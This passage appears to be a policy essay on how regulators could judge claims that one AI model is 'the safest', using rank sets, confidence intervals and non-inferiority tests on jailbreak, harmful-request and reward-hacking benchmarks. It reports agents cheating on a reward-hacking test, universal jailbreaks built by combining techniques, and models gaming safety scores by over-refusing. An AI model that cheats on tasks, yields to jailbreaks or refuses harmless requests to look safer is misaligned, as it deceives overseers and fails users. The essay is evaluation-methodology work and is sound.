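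The front page shows no intervals, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports one for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1% with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points. Astra's lead of 3.3 points is then about 2.0 standard errors, even ignoring the error in Astra's own score. To drop a model with 19 rivals from the best-model set, an evaluator needs a lead of about 2.8 standard errors. Claude Opus 5.5 could therefore still be the best of the 20, unless a scenario-by-scenario comparison made the estimated difference more precise. Gemini 3.8 Flash can clearly be ruled out, because it cheated 62.8% of the time.

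*HELM Safety* has far more items, but one benchmark can still decide the order. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues chose its five benchmarks to cover different risks, including discrimination, violence and fraud. In the scores that the Future of Life Institute retrieved in November 2025, GPT-5 averaged 0.98 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.97. The whole lead came from HarmBench, where they scored 0.98 and 0.92. Their rounded scores on the other four benchmarks have the same average. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.07 behind GPT-5 overall, but almost level with it when HarmBench is left out.

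Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page provides 81 models' individual responses to 400 requests, and its *XSTest* page does the same for 450 prompts that test for excessive caution, so outsiders can compare the models request by request. With 81 models there are 6,480 statements of the form "X is safer than Y", so the correction for multiple comparisons is severe. Even a model with no unsafe answers to the 400 requests could rank ahead only of models with at least 17 unsafe answers (4.25%). The 400 requests are enough to identify weak models but too few to order the best ones.

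### Rank sets for four models

Timm and colleagues publish counts that a reader can use to compute rank sets. They built 1,000 attacks by combining known jailbreak techniques at random and called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Simultaneous rank set |
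|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 4 |

Comparing four models in pairs gives 12 one-sided statements, so with a Bonferroni correction each needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. All 18 attacks that worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on Claude Fable 5, so the paired test gives a p-value of 2⁻¹⁸, or about 0.000004. The same calculation applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the p-values against Grok 4.5 are even smaller.

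For Gemini and Grok, the result depends on how many attacks worked on both. An order is hardest to establish if no attack worked on both. In that case, 63 of 81 attacks favor Gemini, and the p-value is about 0.0000003. More overlap would lower the p-value further. The order of the two models that scored zero remains unresolved.

The rank sets are more informative than the two tiers in the published results, because they also separate Gemini from Grok. But the calculation treats the 1,000 attacks as independent, although they share only 23 core strategies, with about 43 attacks each. If results within a strategy had a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 attacks would be about as informative as 190 independent ones. Gemini's lead over Grok would fall from 5.1 to 2.2 standard errors, which is too little to establish their order, so each could rank third or fourth.

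The 500 expert-made attacks support the original order more strongly. 231 of them worked on Gemini and 385 on Grok, and the lead would still be about 6 standard errors if the correlation were the same. However, one experienced red-teamer chose these attacks, so the result describes that person's selection, not a random sample of attacks.

A stricter test of the gap between the tiers would count strategies instead of attacks. Gemini's 18 universal jailbreaks would have to come from at least eight of the 23 strategies to establish that Gemini is less robust than Claude Fable 5. If they all came from two or three, they would show a weakness to those strategies but would be little evidence of how it handles untried ones.

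*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, also compares the models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The estimate is $58 for Grok 4.5, less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,000 for the other two. The last figure is only a lower bound, so we can't tell from it which of those two is harder to break. On this evidence, the developer of either one may claim that its model is among the two most robust of the four, but not that it is the most robust.

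### What official texts ask for

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) helps developers comply with the AI Act. It reduces some duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with acceptable risks. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant risk benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The Code contains no requirements about ranks and doesn't define "negligible".

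That wording allows two readings with opposite incentives. If the margin of error is whatever the test produces, a developer can pass more easily by running a smaller test, which widens the margin. The other reading requires a negligible margin, so the developer has to test enough to make it small. This second reading amounts to a non-inferiority test, and a regulator could make it explicit by setting the largest acceptable difference in advance.

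NIST's guidance distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy in the wider population, which helps developers explain what their intervals cover. It deals with scores and differences between scores, not confidence sets for ranks. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute developed *HiBayES*, a framework for Bayesian analysis of evaluations whose prompts are grouped, for example by task or subject. An analyst could use its output to calculate a Bayesian probability that a model ranks first.

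EU rules on comparative advertising require advertisers to compare relevant and verifiable features objectively, and courts can order them to prove their factual claims. The US Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. Neither the EU rules nor the FTC's specify what would establish that an AI model is the safest, so a regulator would have to set the statistical standard.

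### A different test for each claim

The right standard depends on what the developer wants to say. The table applies four tests to the five-model example.

| Claim | Evidence required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "A is the safest of the five" | A best-model set that contains only A | Fails, because B is also in the set |
| "A is among the safest three" | A rank set that extends no lower than rank 3 | Passes, with ranks 1 to 3 |
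| "B is no less safe than C" | An upper limit on B's disadvantage that is below a margin chosen in advance | Passes with a margin of 1 point, because the limit is 0.2 points |
| "A is safe enough" | An upper limit on A's unsafe rate that is below an absolute maximum | Passes for a maximum of 5%, fails for 3% |

The timing of the claim also matters. B's simultaneous set runs from rank 1 to rank 4, so B's developer could say that B is among the safest three only if they had registered this claim before the test.

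A regulator should also decide which rivals the comparison must include. Suppose B's developer compares it only with D and E. B leads D by 2.61 standard errors and E by 6.18. With two rivals, a lead of 1.96 standard errors is enough to exclude each of them, so the best-model set contains only B. The developer can then truthfully call B "the safest of the three models tested", even though the ranking is unresolved when A and C are included. A rule could require the comparison to include every model above a certain number of users, or every current flagship model from the main developers.

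A claim that a model is the safest should also specify the hazard. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In the reward-hacking test, the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, well behind the leaders. A developer can therefore be near the top of one safety ranking and much lower in another.

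When safety measures differ on which model ranks first, the top model on a composite score depends on how the measures are weighted. Artificial Analysis averages the refusal rate for harmful requests and the compliance rate for harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. Suppose one model refuses 96% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones, while another refuses 93% and answers 99%. The first model scores higher only if the refusal rate gets more than 75% of the weight. A claim based on such a score should include the weight used and the range of weights over which the model ranks first.

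The claim should also specify whether it concerns a model or a service. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, which may include additional filters, and runs open-weight models locally without such filters. This setup reasonably simulates what a motivated attacker would face, but a company that adds its own filters to an open-weight model might get a different ranking.

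A safety claim about one version of a model may not hold for the next. When Timm and colleagues used the expert-made attacks, they found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, the newer version had a similar number or more. An advertisement should therefore name the tested version, and the developer should withdraw the claim or retest the model when that version changes.

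Ranking is unnecessary when the question is whether a model is safe enough. AILuminate's highest grade requires fewer than 0.1% of answers to violate its standard. On 12,000 prompts, that allows up to 11 violations, but 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1% requires six or fewer. A regulator that adopts such a threshold has to say whether it applies to the observed rate or to the upper confidence limit.

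FAR.AI proposes a different absolute requirement, a minimal standard of resistance to known jailbreaks that governments could use in public procurement. It calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and this caution is justified. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the share of attacks that would work is about 0.3%. Timm and colleagues' techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 working attacks could exist even if the tested ones were drawn independently. A developer that meets the standard could claim that its model resists common attacks, but not that it is immune to them.

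### Experience with league tables

A similar debate took place in the 1990s over comparing schools by examination results, and hospitals and surgeons by patient outcomes. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) argued that such comparisons need intervals, including intervals for ranks, and that many institutions are impossible to separate. In one study they discussed, 46% of the heart surgeons in a New York ranking moved from one half of the list to the other within a year, when a random reshuffle would have moved about half.

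From 2016, England's education department published a confidence interval with each secondary school's Progress 8 score, which measures pupils' progress since primary school. It described a school as average if the interval included the national average, so parents could see that a school with a slightly negative score had not necessarily done worse than most.

Newspapers nevertheless continued to print schools in rank order. A list with a first and a last place is easier to read than hundreds of overlapping intervals, and anyone with the scores can make one. The same will probably happen with AI models, so rules have to cover the claims that developers make from an official body's results as well as how that body presents them.

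Intervals around past results also don't measure how a school will perform in the future. Leckie and Goldstein (2009), in *The Limitations of Using School League Tables to Inform School Choice*, pointed out that parents need to predict a school's results several years ahead, when their own child will take the examinations. Once Leckie and Goldstein allowed for the uncertainty of that prediction, very few schools differed clearly from the average or from one another. A company that signs a three-year contract based on this month's safety ranking has the same problem, because the developer will probably replace the model several times in that period.

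Wide rank sets were largely unavoidable in school tables because a school can't enter more pupils for last year's examination. A developer can usually narrow a model's interval by running another thousand prompts, so wide rank sets for AI models often reflect a decision about how much to spend on testing.

### Who has to prove the difference?

Critics can object that rank sets help weak developers, who might advertise a model whose set runs from 1 to 14 as "statistically tied for first". Suppose a sixth candidate gives 3 unsafe answers to 100 prompts. Its rate is 1 percentage point higher than A's, which is less than one standard error, so the data don't show that it is less safe than A.

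A regulator should require separate evidence for a claim that models are tied. The upper limit for the sixth model's disadvantage is about 3.9 points, so the model fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point.

This answer also stops rewarding developers for running small tests. Suppose the reference model has a true unsafe rate of 2%. One possible rule lets a developer call its model "as safe" unless a one-sided 5% test shows that it is worse. The other requires the developer to show, at the same level, that its model is at most 1 percentage point worse. The table gives the approximate probabilities of passing under each rule.

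| Prompts per model | Model with a true rate of 5% passes if others must prove it worse | Model with a true rate of 2% passes if its developer must prove it close |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 43% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 48% |
| 4,000 | Almost 0% | 94% |

Whoever claims that a model is "safest", "among the safest three" or "as safe as" another should have to prove it. The developer of a safe model benefits from testing more when the claimant has to prove that the model is close to another in safety. If others had to prove a difference instead, the developer of an unsafe model would benefit from testing as little as possible.

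Requiring developers to prove their safety claims makes those claims expensive for small developers, who may have a safe model but no budget for thousands of graded conversations. A regulator could reduce the expense by running a common test itself or by letting developers use results from an independent evaluator. It shouldn't lower the standard of proof for small developers, because users face the same risk from an unsafe model whatever the size of the company that made it.

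A minimum sample size is a useful addition, mainly for rankings that make no explicit claim. The regulator could require the one-sided 95% limit for a difference between two models to lie no more than δ above the observed difference. For two models with unsafe rates near *p*, this requires

*n* = 1.645² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/δ²

independent prompts per model. With rates near 3%, that is about 1,600 prompts for a δ of 1 point and 6,300 for half a point.

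The rule should set a maximum standard error, calculated from scenario families, rather than a minimum number of prompts, which developers could easily reach with variants of the same few scenarios.

### Gaming the ranking

Publishing ranks can make a service worse even as reported performance improves. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania. They found that providers responded by selecting healthier patients, and that outcomes became worse for sicker ones.

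A model can also look safer by refusing more. Artificial Analysis includes harmless requests in its index because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the highest score. Developers can also train against known test items, so Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private, and FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks. This secrecy reduces gaming but makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. A regulator could partly resolve this conflict by giving independent auditors access to the items and publishing each model's results under anonymous item numbers. The published results would be enough to compute paired differences and rank sets.

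Rank sets weaken one incentive to game the test. In a simple ordered list, a gain of a tenth of a point can move a developer from second place to first. If the developer may claim first place only when every rival has dropped out of the best-model set, such a small gain usually gives it no new claim to advertise. But a developer just short of excluding a rival still has a reason to try another variant or another judge. The regulator therefore also needs a plan registered before the test and a log of every variant tried, including those the developer never released.

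For the five-model example, an acceptable statement would be: "In a preregistered test on 1,000 prompts, version A was among the three models with the lowest unsafe rates, out of five tested (95% confidence). The test did not establish whether A or B was safer." Alongside this statement, the developer would have to publish the prompt population, the judge, the models compared and the date. With these data, A's developer couldn't call it "the safest model".
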